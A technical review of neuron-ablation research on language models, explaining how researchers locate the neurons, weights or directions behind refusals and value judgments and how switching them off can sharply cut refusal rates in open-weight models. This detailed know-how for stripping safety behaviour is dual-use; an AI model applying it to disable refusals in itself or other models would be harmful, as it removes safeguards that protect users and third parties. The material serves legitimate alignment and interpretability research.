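# How sensitive language models' learned values are to switching off neurons

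## Neurons, ablation and what counts as a value commitment

In this report, a value commitment is a tendency, learned in training, for a large language model to favour one kind of answer over another on grounds of value. For example, models refuse to help with a poisoning, recommend the honest option in a story about a lost wallet, and are more likely to complete a sentence about cruelty with "wrong" than with "fine". In ablation studies, researchers test how robust a value commitment is by looking for the neurons (small computing units inside the model) that seem to underlie it, switching them off, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

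How much of a value commitment survives ablation varies greatly between models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, switched off fewer than a hundred of roughly a million neurons in each of two Qwen models that take both text and images. The smaller model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 93% to 6%, and the larger model's fell from 98% to 87%. The central question is whether the strength of a commitment in the intact model predicts how much of it ablation will destroy, and if so, whether strongly aligned models lose more or less.

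### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, typically a few thousand numbers long, which researchers call the hidden state or the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

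Two kinds of component add to each token's vector. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of a request can reflect a word at its beginning. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately, and the neurons are its hidden units.

The arithmetic of the block is short enough to write out. In the notation of Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, a first matrix W₁ turns the incoming vector x into D numbers, a nonlinear function σ reshapes each of them, and a second matrix W₂ turns the result back into a vector of the original length: σ(xW₁)W₂. Neuron j is the j-th of the D numbers in the middle, and its value on a given input is its activation, aⱼ. Multiplying by W₂ amounts to taking a fixed vector wⱼ for each neuron, scaling it by the activation, and adding everything up:

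output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_D w_D

D is usually about four times the length of the stream's vector, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed a reading of the sum that is still used, in which a neuron's incoming weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and wⱼ is the value stored under that key. So a neuron can only add more or less of its own fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call it a "context-gated steering vector". If wⱼ raises the score of "Sorry" and lowers that of "Sure", the neuron pushes towards refusal whenever it is active.

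In recent models, each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the incoming vector, a "gate" value and an "up" value, but its output is still one number times one fixed vector. Li and colleagues count the gate and up values as separate neurons and also include channels of the attention output, so their "fewer than a hundred neurons" are not quite the same units as the neurons of Hu and colleagues.

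There are two reasons to study neurons, which are in the feed-forward layers, rather than attention heads. First, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved weights from an aligned model into its base counterpart and found that the feed-forward weights transferred refusal far better than the attention weights did, though only on prompts chosen because the two models had disagreed about them. Second, recent work suggests that neurons may be worth studying individually, which most interpretability researchers had doubted for years because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse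 in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the learned features that researchers had adopted in their place.

Researchers still disagree about how many neurons a language model uses at any moment. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert blocks of one Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 as in the smallest. Ablating fifty neurons therefore disables a smaller share of a large model than of a small one.

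### Ways of switching a unit off

Zero ablation sets aⱼ to zero at every token, which removes the neuron's term from the sum. The method is simple and drastic. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero need not be a neutral value for a neuron. Later layers may depend on a neuron's steady nonzero activation, and removing it can impair the model in ways unrelated to its values.

Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. If a neuron's activation is 2 on ordinary requests and 5 on harmful ones, zero ablation on a harmful request reduces it from 5 to 0, while mean ablation over ordinary requests reduces it only to 2. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes mean ablation as deleting the information that "varies across the distribution" and keeping what is constant. The choice of reference set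 matters because averaging over harmful requests would leave the activation at 5. Li and colleagues average over harmless requests, which in effect tests what the model would have done if the request had looked safe.

Experience with mean ablation is mixed. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of the models that score answers during alignment training, tried both methods and settled on zero ablation because the effects of mean ablation varied much more from model to model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablated attention heads, found that the mean variants that were feasible to run often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. It also acknowledges that a large effect from zero ablation shows only that the model needs the component in the narrow sense that it breaks down when the component is removed completely.

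Weight pruning changes a model's stored parameters instead of its activations. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, set a neuron's outgoing weights to zero. Since the neuron contributes aⱼwⱼ, zeroing the weights wⱼ has exactly the same effect as zeroing the activation aⱼ, except that the change is permanent and saved with the model. Pruning can also delete single weights scattered over many neurons without switching any neuron off completely, and such a result can't be expressed as a number of neurons.

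Removing a direction is a different operation, because it acts on the stream and not on the units that write to it. For a direction v of length one, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

which erases whatever the stream held along v, no matter which heads or neurons put it there. Several groups have shown that a model can stop refusing after the removal of a single direction. It would be a mistake to read that as a fact about a few neurons, since a great many may write along the same direction, and a model could keep refusing after losing fifty of them.

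Any of these operations harms a model a little wherever it is applied, so careful studies include a random control, which applies the same ablation to an equal number of randomly chosen units. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) removed ten attention heads that they had linked to moral judgment. This shrank the gap between how their models scored acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads shrank it by 1 to 3%. A small loss doesn't prove that the removed part was unimportant, because other parts of the network can take over its role (self-repair).

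### What each stage of training contributes

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no settled habit of refusing anything. In alignment training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then on human preferences. For the preference step they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people rated highly, or direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

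Some value commitments come mostly from pre-training and others from alignment training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied four open-weight models from three families and found that their representation of moral matters forms during pre-training and is only rotated by alignment training. The refusal mechanism, however, formed almost entirely during alignment training. It drew little on the moral representation, and about three quarters of what caused a refusal lay outside it. Liga and colleagues' comparison of seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions is consistent with the finding about moral representation. The relative contributions of the attention heads to a moral judgment hardly changed between the two versions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

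Alignment training probably creates the refusal mechanism by rearranging components the model already has. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), small models learned to refuse one of two copying tasks through the components that had previously mattered most for those tasks. Shone and Dunlap likewise report that fine-tuned models reuse neuron functions from pre-training. Still, an ablation study that measures refusals mostly tests what alignment training added, while one that measures moral verdicts mostly tests something the base model already had, so there is no reason to expect the two to be equally fragile.

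### Three ways to measure a commitment

The most common measure is the refusal rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model declines. To identify refusals, Li and colleagues use a list of 17 stock phrases such as "I cannot" for quick passes and have another language model, GPT-4o, judge the answers for their main results. Liu and colleagues use a finer-grained measure, the refusal margin, which they call the logit gap. They average the scores the model gives to refusing words such as "Sorry" at the start of its answer and subtract the average for complying words such as "Sure". A positive margin predicts a refusal, and the margin's sign matched the model's actual response for 94 to 100% of harmful prompts in three model families. The margin can show that refusal has weakened even when no answer has changed.

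Hu and colleagues measure choices in dilemmas instead. They had GPT-4o-mini write short first-person stories around twelve Chinese social values, including equality, integrity and dedication. Each story sets a value against a temptation, such as social responsibility against personal interest, and ends with two courses of action, one that upholds the value and one that violates it. The score, called the support rate, is the tested model's average support for the option that upholds the value, across 200 test stories per value. It captures commitments that never show up as refusals, but it depends heavily on the stories, and the same model could give quite different support to the same value in English and in Chinese.

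Liga and colleagues measure a model's preference between moral verdicts without asking it to do anything. They show it an unfinished sentence, "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", add up the probabilities of 14 approving next words (such as right, acceptable and justified) and subtract the total for 14 disapproving ones. They repeat this with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting", and the difference between the two results is the strength of the preference. This method works on base models, whereas refusal rates don't really, but ranking mockery below comfort shows only that a model can tell them apart, not that it would act accordingly.

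Alignment strength is the intact model's score on the chosen measure, which is how often, or by how wide a margin, the model shows the commitment. Sensitivity is how much of the commitment a given ablation removes. It can be expressed as the absolute drop, which is the score before ablation minus the score after, or as the retained share, which is the score after divided by the score before. A model that falls from 90% to 60% has an absolute drop of 30 points and a retained share of two thirds. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) plots the absolute drop alongside the fraction of the original refusals that ablation removed, which is one minus the retained share, or one third in this example.

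The drop in points and the share of the score retained can rank models' sensitivity differently. A model that falls from 90% to 60% and one that falls from 45% to 30% both retain two thirds of their score, but the first loses 30 points and the second loses 15. A model that starts at 20% cannot lose 30 points at all. This matters because the central question is how sensitivity varies with the starting score. The same retained share can also mean different things on different measures. In a dilemma with two options, where random choice would score 50%, the fall from 90% to 60% removes three quarters of the model's lead over chance.

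### Why it matters, and three answers

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people fine-tune them on new data, compress them to save memory, and edit them. The commitments the developer tested may not survive these changes. If a commitment rests on a few units, it may be shallower than the model's behaviour suggests, and ablation can test for this before someone damages the commitment by accident. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which proposes a training method to address the problem, argues that plain refusal training reinforces only the neurons that already encode refusal, leaving the model vulnerable whenever something suppresses them. The security company Palo Alto Networks, in *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, goes further and places refusal in a "thin template layer" that even a normal optimisation run could shift.

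That last claim is stronger than its evidence, a study by Liu and colleagues, who work at the same company. When they removed fifty neurons, the form of the answer changed for 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but only three answers complied, all with disclaimers. The thin layer determined the wording of the refusal, and most of the decision to refuse survived without it. Ablation also targets specific neurons in a way that ordinary fine-tuning would hardly reproduce, so high sensitivity is a warning sign but doesn't predict how fine-tuning would change a model's values.

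Research results suggest three different answers to how the strength of a model's alignment affects its sensitivity to ablation. Stronger alignment may be easier to disturb. Hu and colleagues use this to explain why Mistral, the model with the highest support for most of the values they studied, lost more than Llama 3. Li and colleagues' figures suggest instead that stronger alignment may withstand more, since each of their models that had refused over 95% of direct harmful requests lost fewer points than any model that had refused less. A third possibility is that alignment strength matters little compared with architecture. This interpretation draws on Liu and colleagues' finding that ablation cut the refusal margin by 61% in a Qwen model but left Gemma's unchanged.

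## How the neurons that carry a value are located

The studies behind these three answers chose which neurons to switch off in different ways, and that choice can make a model look fragile or robust. A model will seem robust if the search misses the neurons behind a behaviour, and fragile if it picks out neurons the model needs for everything, because the behaviour then disappears along with the model's other abilities.

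Researchers cannot test every combination of neurons. Qwen3-4B, a small model, has 350,208 feed-forward neurons, and the number of ways to choose fifty of them has more than 200 digits. Researchers therefore score each neuron with a rule that is quick to compute, then intervene on the top scorers to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The five methods below differ mainly in the scoring rule, and each rule reflects a guess about what a neuron that carries a value would look like.

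### Contrasting activations

The simplest guess is that such a neuron behaves differently when the value is present. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied it to alignment training itself. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models on ordinary conversations and then used direct preference optimisation to make them prefer harmless answers. Comparing a neuron across two models makes sense only if it does the same job in both, so they chose a form of training that rescales each neuron's activation and leaves its incoming weights and output vector alone. They then ran both versions of each model over the same text and gave every neuron a change score:

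S = √( average over answer tokens of (a_before − a_after)² )

A neuron whose activation differs by 0.3, 0 and 0.4 on three tokens scores 0.29. Few neurons changed much. In Llama 2, only 876 of about 341,000 neurons scored above 0.1.

Chen and colleagues tested the neurons' causal role by copying their activations into another model rather than by ablating them. For each token of an answer, they copied the activations of the 20,000 top-scoring neurons (3 to 6% of the total) from the aligned model into the unaligned one, then repeated the procedure with the new token added to the text. On their main benchmark, the patched models recovered over 90% of the aligned models' safety score. Copying an equal number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The selected neurons can therefore make an unaligned model safer, but this test does not show whether the aligned model would stop refusing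 without them.

The change score also picks up everything else that preference training altered. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search on models trained to be helpful, about 15,000 neurons appeared on both the safety and helpfulness lists. Giving these shared neurons the helpful model's activations made the safe model more helpful and less safe, while giving them the safe model's activations made the helpful model safer and less helpful. Most of the "safety neurons" could equally be called helpfulness neurons. Their output vectors don't show which name fits better. The top neurons in Llama 2 included some that promote conjunctions, closing brackets and words for food, and none had an obvious connection with harm.

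The same kind of contrast works within a single model if the prompts supply it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, took four broad values from a psychological questionnaire, the Schwartz Values Survey: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement. They wrote descriptions of people who hold each value and of people who hold its opposite, and had the model answer everyday questions under one description or the other. For each neuron they summed the activation over all tokens and recorded how often the sum was positive, p⁺ under the value and p⁻ under its opposite. The score is the difference:

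δ = p⁺ − p⁻

If a neuron's sum is positive on 62% of the prompts that describe the value and 57% of the prompts that describe its opposite, δ is the difference, 0.05. Neurons with δ above 0.03 count as promoting the value, and those with δ below −0.03 as opposing it. Su and colleagues chose this threshold because it kept the value ratings high and the text readable, so they selected the neurons partly by the outcome those neurons were meant to explain.

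They tested the neurons by amplifying those on one side, suppressing those on the other, and having a language model rate how strongly the answers expressed the value. They did not switch all the neurons off, because they consider that test meaningless for values. In most comparisons, their neurons shifted the ratings more than neurons found by three earlier methods. This is decent evidence that the neurons influence what the model writes, but weaker evidence that they carry its own commitments. A neuron that detects words about tradition, or that helps the model play an assigned character, would show the same contrast. The score also ignores the size of the activation, so a neuron whose sum rises from 1 to 50 under the value gets a δ of zero.

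### Selectivity by entropy

Hu and colleagues start from a narrower guess, that a neuron carrying one value should stay mostly quiet for the others. They adapted their score from earlier work on neurons that respond to a single language. For each of their twelve values, they fed the model 6,000 dilemma stories, each with a rationale for the choice that upholds the value. A neuron's activation frequency for a value, p_v, is the share of tokens in that value's stories on which its activation is above zero. Dividing each frequency by the sum of all twelve gives proportions p̂_v that add up to one, and the score is the entropy of those proportions:

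H = −(p̂₁ ln p̂₁ + p̂₂ ln p̂₂ + … + p̂₁₂ ln p̂₁₂)

Entropy is low when one proportion dominates and highest when all are equal. Suppose there were only four values and a neuron had activation frequencies of 0.40, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for them. The frequencies sum to 0.50, so the proportions are 0.8, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. The four terms of the entropy are about 0.18, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.13, which add up to 0.71 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). A neuron equally active for all four values would have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. With twelve values, the maximum is 2.48 nats.

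Hu and colleagues keep the 1.5% of neurons with the lowest entropy for English text and the lowest 2% for Chinese. In Mistral, 1.5% is about 6,900 of some 459,000 neurons. They then link each neuron to every value for which its activation frequency is high enough. The second step is needed because dividing the frequencies by their sum discards the overall level of activity. For example, a rarely active neuron with frequencies of 0.0040, 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002 would also have an entropy of 0.71.

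Because the cut-off is a fixed share, the search returns thousands of neurons whether or not the model has any that specialise in values. The most likely false positives are neurons that respond to a topic. Stories about the rule of law mention courts and police more often than stories about friendliness do, so the search would easily select a neuron that responds to legal vocabulary. Switching off the neurons for a value mostly lowered support for that same value, which is some evidence that they carry it. But a model that could no longer process legal vocabulary properly might also choose differently in stories about the law. The neurons for justice and for the rule of law overlapped heavily, which could reflect either related values or shared legal vocabulary.

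The list of neurons found for a value also depends on the text researchers choose to represent it. When Hu and colleagues replaced their stories for equality and the rule of law with items from existing benchmarks, ablation changed the model's support for those two values much less. They take this as a sign that their own stories are better.

An entropy-based search would also discard a neuron that favoured the decent option in every story, because it would be equally active for all twelve values and so have the highest possible entropy. If a model's commitments rest on general neurons like this, the method can't find them, but comparing activations between decent and indecent conduct might.

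### Subtracting what ordinary tasks need

The methods so far look at when neurons are active. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored the parameters by how much the model's answers depend on them. What they call a neuron is a single weight, one entry in one of the model's matrices. Their main score comes from research on making networks smaller:

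I(W) = average over examples of | W × ∂L/∂W |

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the given answer, and the gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight W changes. The product of the weight and its gradient estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01.

Wei and colleagues computed this score twice for Llama 2 chat models, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. Removing the weights that scored highest on the refusals did destroy the smaller model's safety, but it also cut average accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Producing a refusal requires reading the request and writing grammatical sentences, so the top of the list was full of weights that serve everything the model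 does. They therefore subtracted one list from the other:

S = (top weights for safety) − (top weights for ordinary tasks)

If weights A, B and C are most important for refusing, and B and D for ordinary tasks, the difference is A and C, which are important for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. Removing all such weights, about 3% of the total, ended most refusals with far less damage to other abilities.

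The result depends heavily on the second dataset. Weights that refusals require and ordinary instructions don't will stay in the difference, and these could include weights used to recognise the vocabulary of crime or compose an apology. The subtraction also discards every weight that serves both purposes, so it leaves only the part of the safety machinery that can be separated from the rest, which may be a small part of the whole. Because the score uses an absolute value, a weight that works against refusal can rank as high as one that works for it. The gradient also describes the effect of a small change to one weight, while the experiment completely removes many weights at once.

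### Probing, then testing each neuron

Wei and colleagues also tried probes as an alternative to the subtraction. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's activations. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, probes on more than half of the attention heads distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy, but removing the heads with the most accurate probes isolated safety less well than the subtraction did.

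An older study had given the likely reason, which is that a model can encode information in places where it doesn't use it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked units in two multilingual models by relevance to grammatical features such as number and tense. Their units were the 768 dimensions of a word's vector, not feed-forward neurons. Two of the rankings came from trained probes, and a third compared each unit's average value across categories, such as singular and plural. A classifier given the third ranking's top units did not do especially well. But when they altered the units inside the model, that ranking identified the units the model was using more reliably than either probe's ranking did.

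The second problem they found is that researchers had judged such rankings by the accuracy of a probe that sees only the top-ranked neurons. In some of their tests, one type of probe was more accurate with a random or deliberately reversed ranking than another type was with its own best ranking. High accuracy may therefore be due to a good probe and reveal little about the neurons.

Li and colleagues use a probe only to draw up a list of suspects. To keep it from learning the topic of a request, they label each example by what the model did, keeping harmful requests that it refused and harmless ones that it answered, and discarding the rest. They then score each unit by Cohen's d, the difference between its average activations in the two groups divided by their pooled standard deviation:

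d = (mean when refusing − mean when answering) / standard deviation

With averages of 5 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, d is 2. The probe determines only the sign of the score, so the first stage is closer to the plain comparison of averages that Antverg and Belinkov favoured than to a ranking by probe weights. Units more than three standard deviations from their layer's average become candidates, which narrows about a million units to some 2,000.

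The causal test then takes the candidates one at a time. Li and colleagues replace a candidate's activation with its average on harmless requests and measure how far this lowers the probability that the answer begins like a refusal, averaged over 250 harmful requests. They do the same to 300 control neurons, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the candidates, and express each candidate's effect relative to theirs:

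Z = (candidate's average effect − controls' average effect) / controls' standard deviation

If 2,000 neurons had no effect, about 100 would still pass a test at the 5% level by chance. The cut-off is therefore tightened using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, so that, on average, at most 5% of the neurons on the final list should be false discoveries. This guarantee depends on how accurately the chance distribution is modelled. A cut-off this strict lies far out in the distribution's tail, where 300 controls provide few or no examples, and the calculation assumes that the tail follows a normal curve.

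Because of self-repair, a single search would miss any backup neuron that has no measurable effect until the neuron it backs up is switched off. Li and colleagues therefore hold the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and run the whole search again, up to three times. The first round found only 38 to 78% of the eventual total. In one Qwen model the rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons, which suggests that few were left to find. In Gemma 4 they confirmed 64, 29 and 30, so a fourth round would probably have found more. Every round could also miss two neurons that fully compensate for each other, because switching off either one alone changes nothing.

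Even with these precautions, a confirmed neuron may control only how a refusal begins, because the search selects neurons by their effect on the opening word and can't screen out those that control only the phrasing. Li and colleagues checked for this by measuring the loss of refusals after ablation in two ways, using GPT-4o's judgments and the presence of stock phrases. Across ten models, the ratio of the GPT-4o loss to the stock-phrase loss ranged from 0.09 to 1.88. A ratio of 0.09 means that the stock phrases largely disappeared while the model went on refusing in other words.

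Their experiment with images also suggests that neurons can pass a causal test with controls and still be responding to peculiarities of the dataset. The same procedure, applied to harmful pictures with a neutral question, confirmed between zero and nine neurons per model. Ablating them lowered refusals by as much as 40 points on pictures like those used in the search, but had little consistent effect on pictures from other sources.

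### Signed importance

Liu and colleagues combine two quantities that the other methods keep apart: how much a neuron's activity changes when the behaviour is at stake, and how directly the neuron can affect the answer. The second can be read from the weights. Let d be the direction in the final hidden state that raises the refusal margin, which they obtain by subtracting the average output weights of the complying words from those of the refusing words. The coupling of neuron n is the overlap between that direction and the neuron's own output vector wₙ:

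cₙ = d · wₙ

For the first quantity, they run the model on pairs of prompts that are nearly the same except for a feature that should trigger the behaviour, and record the change in activation, Δaₙ. The importance is the product:

Iₙ = cₙ × Δaₙ

If a neuron has a coupling of 0.4 and its activation falls from 5 to 2, its importance is −1.2, so this change alone should lower the refusal margin by about 1.2. A neuron whose activation changes by 10 but whose coupling is 0.01 has an importance of only 0.1. An activation contrast would rank the second neuron higher because its activation changes more.

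The name "signed importance" is a little misleading, because the final ranking averages the squared products over many pairs and so drops the sign. The sign of the coupling still separates neurons that push towards refusing words from those that push towards complying words. Computing the ranking takes only two runs of the model per pair and no gradients. To validate it, Liu and colleagues ablated the top fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B and, for comparison, fifty random neurons from the same layers. Ablating the random neurons moved the refusal margin by only 0.2%. They also copied the top neurons' activations from harmful prompts into six harmless ones, and the model refused all six.

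The product is a good estimate only if the contributions of separate neurons are additive. For pairs of neurons in Qwen3-4B with measurable effects, Liu and colleagues found that the joint effect differed from the sum by about 2%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 6% for pairs within a layer and 26% for pairs in different layers. In two other models, the individual effects were too small for the test to be informative. The coupling also ignores what later layers do to a neuron's output. Gemma models rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which makes the plain formula rank neurons in early layers too high, so Liu and colleagues had to derive a correction.

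The list of neurons is also sensitive to the words that define the margin. Cutting the complying words from five to two preserved 78 to 86% of the top fifty neurons, but replacing the refusing word with a different one preserved only 30%. Liu and colleagues regard this low overlap as appropriate, since a different word defines a different behaviour, but it should worry anyone who wants to find a single set of neurons for refusal. Changing the kind of prompt pair mattered less than replacing the refusing word. Any two of the three kinds tested had 31 to 36 of the top fifty neurons in common.

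A high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a causal role. The method found fifty high-scoring neurons for each of eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Switching off those neurons had a large effect on refusal and on standing up to a user's false claims, but none on the other six behaviours, which included recalling facts and choosing a language. The neurons found for those six responded to the change in the prompt but didn't cause the change in the answer, and only switching them off revealed this.

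### How far the methods agree

The number of neurons identified varies widely between studies, and much of the difference comes from the stopping rule. Chen and colleagues added neurons until safety was nearly restored, and arrived at 20,000. Hu and colleagues took a fixed percentage, which gave several thousand for twelve values together. Li and colleagues stopped at statistical significance, which gave 48 to 130. Liu and colleagues settled on fifty by rounding up from the point where further ablation had little extra effect. A claim that some value depends on "only" so many neurons therefore partly reflects where the researchers decided to stop.

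In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven scoring rules under the same causal test. They switched off rows of weight matrices, in both the attention and feed-forward parts of the model, by setting them to zero. They first tested whether each rule could tell important rows from dispensable ones by removing the 30% of rows it ranked lowest. If a rule works, this should do limited damage to the model's predictions.

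Two attribution methods, which trace a model's output back to the components that produced it, performed best. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the rows that integrated gradients ranked lowest gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 98. Ranking by average activation instead gave about 140,000, which means the model no longer worked. Ranking by average activation was far less accurate than relevance propagation but more stable. Its scores from 8 text samples and from 128 had a correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.913 for relevance propagation.

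Chen and colleagues report that five training runs with different random seeds gave lists of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%, and Liu and colleagues report that the lists from two halves of their prompts shared 47 of 50 neurons. These figures show that the procedures are repeatable, but a procedure can repeatedly select the wrong neurons. The causal tests in both papers are stronger evidence that the selected neurons carry the value.

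Eswar and colleagues then tested each rule on refusal, using it to find rows that promote compliance with harmful requests more than with matched harmless ones. They zeroed those rows to see whether refusals increased. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the rows chosen by relevance propagation raised the refusal rate on requests about crime to 93%, compared with 26% for random rows from the same layers. Zeroing the rows chosen by average activation instead lowered refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%. Because the experiment adds refusals rather than removing them, it bears on ablation only indirectly. The edited models also refused many more harmless requests that sounded alarming, so the rows may control caution in general.

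Eswar and colleagues found that relevance propagation and integrated gradients chose largely different rows. Only 3 to 6% of all the rows on either top list were on both, compared with about 0.5% for a random list, yet both sets produced refusals. They conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient and explicitly decline to claim that any of them is necessary. If so, two research groups could publish almost entirely different lists of "refusal neurons" for the same model and both be right, and a model that still refuses after the neurons on one list are switched off may be relying on another.

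Neither attribution method was consistently better. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, but the two methods split the comparisons evenly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues also found no consistently best method when they compared signed importance with three gradient methods. The table shows how much the refusal margin fell after ablating the fifty neurons ranked highest by each method.

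| Model | Signed importance | Integrated gradients | Gradient × activation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 29% | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 38% | 45% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 63% | 47% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 64% | 55% | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 49% | 40% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 43% | 42% | 38% |

With fifty neurons, Liu and colleagues' method, signed importance, is clearly ahead only on Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely. Integrated gradients beats it on Llama and on the two larger Qwen models, although Liu and colleagues summarise the comparison as a win for their method on Qwen and a loss on Llama.

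The models' order of sensitivity changes with the locating method, which is a bigger problem for comparing models than the question of which method works best. Qwen3-4B is the most sensitive of the six models when judged by signed importance, but the second least sensitive, behind both Llamas, when judged by integrated gradients. The models, the number of neurons and the measure of refusal are the same in both columns. A study that applies one locating method to several model families therefore measures both how much each model depends on a few neurons and how well the method suits that model.

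## The view that stronger alignment is easier to disturb

Hu and colleagues' April 2025 comparison of Mistral with Llama 3 supports this view most directly. They reasoned that Mistral lost more support because its stronger initial alignment made it "more susceptible to perturbations". Their paper gives this explanation only one sentence, but it fits the broader idea that alignment training concentrates a behaviour in a small part of the model, where a targeted ablation can remove it.

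### Twelve values in four models

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, C-Voice, covers prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. The definitions are specific to China. For example, prosperity includes military strength, and freedom includes a nation's right to choose its own path of development. A model can therefore score low even if it does everything its developer trained it to do.

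Hu and colleagues wanted to measure behaviour rather than opinions, because people often fail to act on the values they profess. But their test is closer to an opinion poll. They ask the model to write down, as a percentage, how likely it would be to support each option, and tell it not to refuse. They then average these percentages to get the support rate. If a model writes 80% before ablation and 70% afterwards, its support has fallen ten points, but it still prefers the same option. Ablation could also lower the figure by changing how the model handles percentages, without affecting its view of the story.

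Two of the models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, were trained mainly on English text, while Qwen2.5 7B and InternLM3 8B are more proficient in Chinese. Before any ablation, the pattern of support for the values was largely similar across the four models, especially in English. Support was high for dedication, prosperity and equality, and low for freedom, friendliness and patriotism. The overall level of support differed, with Mistral highest on most values and Qwen2.5 lowest. Support for patriotism was higher in Chinese than in English, while support for prosperity and dedication was lower.

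Hu and colleagues then set the neurons for one value to zero and retested the model on all twelve values, repeating this for each value's neurons. This gave a grid of 144 changes for each model and language. If the neurons were specific to their values, the largest drops should lie on the diagonal, where the neurons and the stories belong to the same value, and most did. Mistral had more of its largest drops there than Llama 3, and its support fell further. Of the two models with better Chinese, Qwen2.5 lost more support than InternLM3.

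Switching off neurons found using Chinese text had a larger effect than switching off those found using English text. Hu and colleagues suggest that Chinese text gives a clearer signal about Chinese values. But their cut-offs selected a third more neurons for Chinese than for English, which alone could explain the larger effect.

### Why training might concentrate a commitment

Hu and colleagues don't explain why strong alignment should make a model more susceptible, but research on refusal suggests a mechanism. Pre-training probably spreads general abilities such as grammar across much of the network, because almost every text uses them. Alignment training is much shorter and rewards a narrower kind of behaviour, so it may work mainly by strengthening a few units that already suit the purpose. Longer alignment training would then make the model refuse more reliably but also make its refusals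 depend more on those units, and so more sensitive to switching them off.

This would make a model fragile only to targeted ablation. Removing 1% of neurons at random removes, on average, 1% of the neurons that carry a commitment, whether there are fifty of them or fifty thousand. But if there are only fifty, a search that finds them can remove the whole commitment by ablating just those neurons.

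In 2024, Wei and colleagues found early evidence that refusal is concentrated in a small part of a model. They traced most refusals in Llama 2 chat models to about 3% of the weights. They also split each weight matrix into simple components, called ranks, and looked for those that mattered for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, badly weakened refusal but left most general ability intact. They proposed measuring how brittle a model's alignment is by how few weights or ranks its refusals depend on.

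Wei and colleagues tested only Llama 2 chat models, which they chose because the developer had trained them extensively for safety. They had no weakly aligned model for comparison, so their result can't show that refusal becomes sparser as alignment gets stronger.

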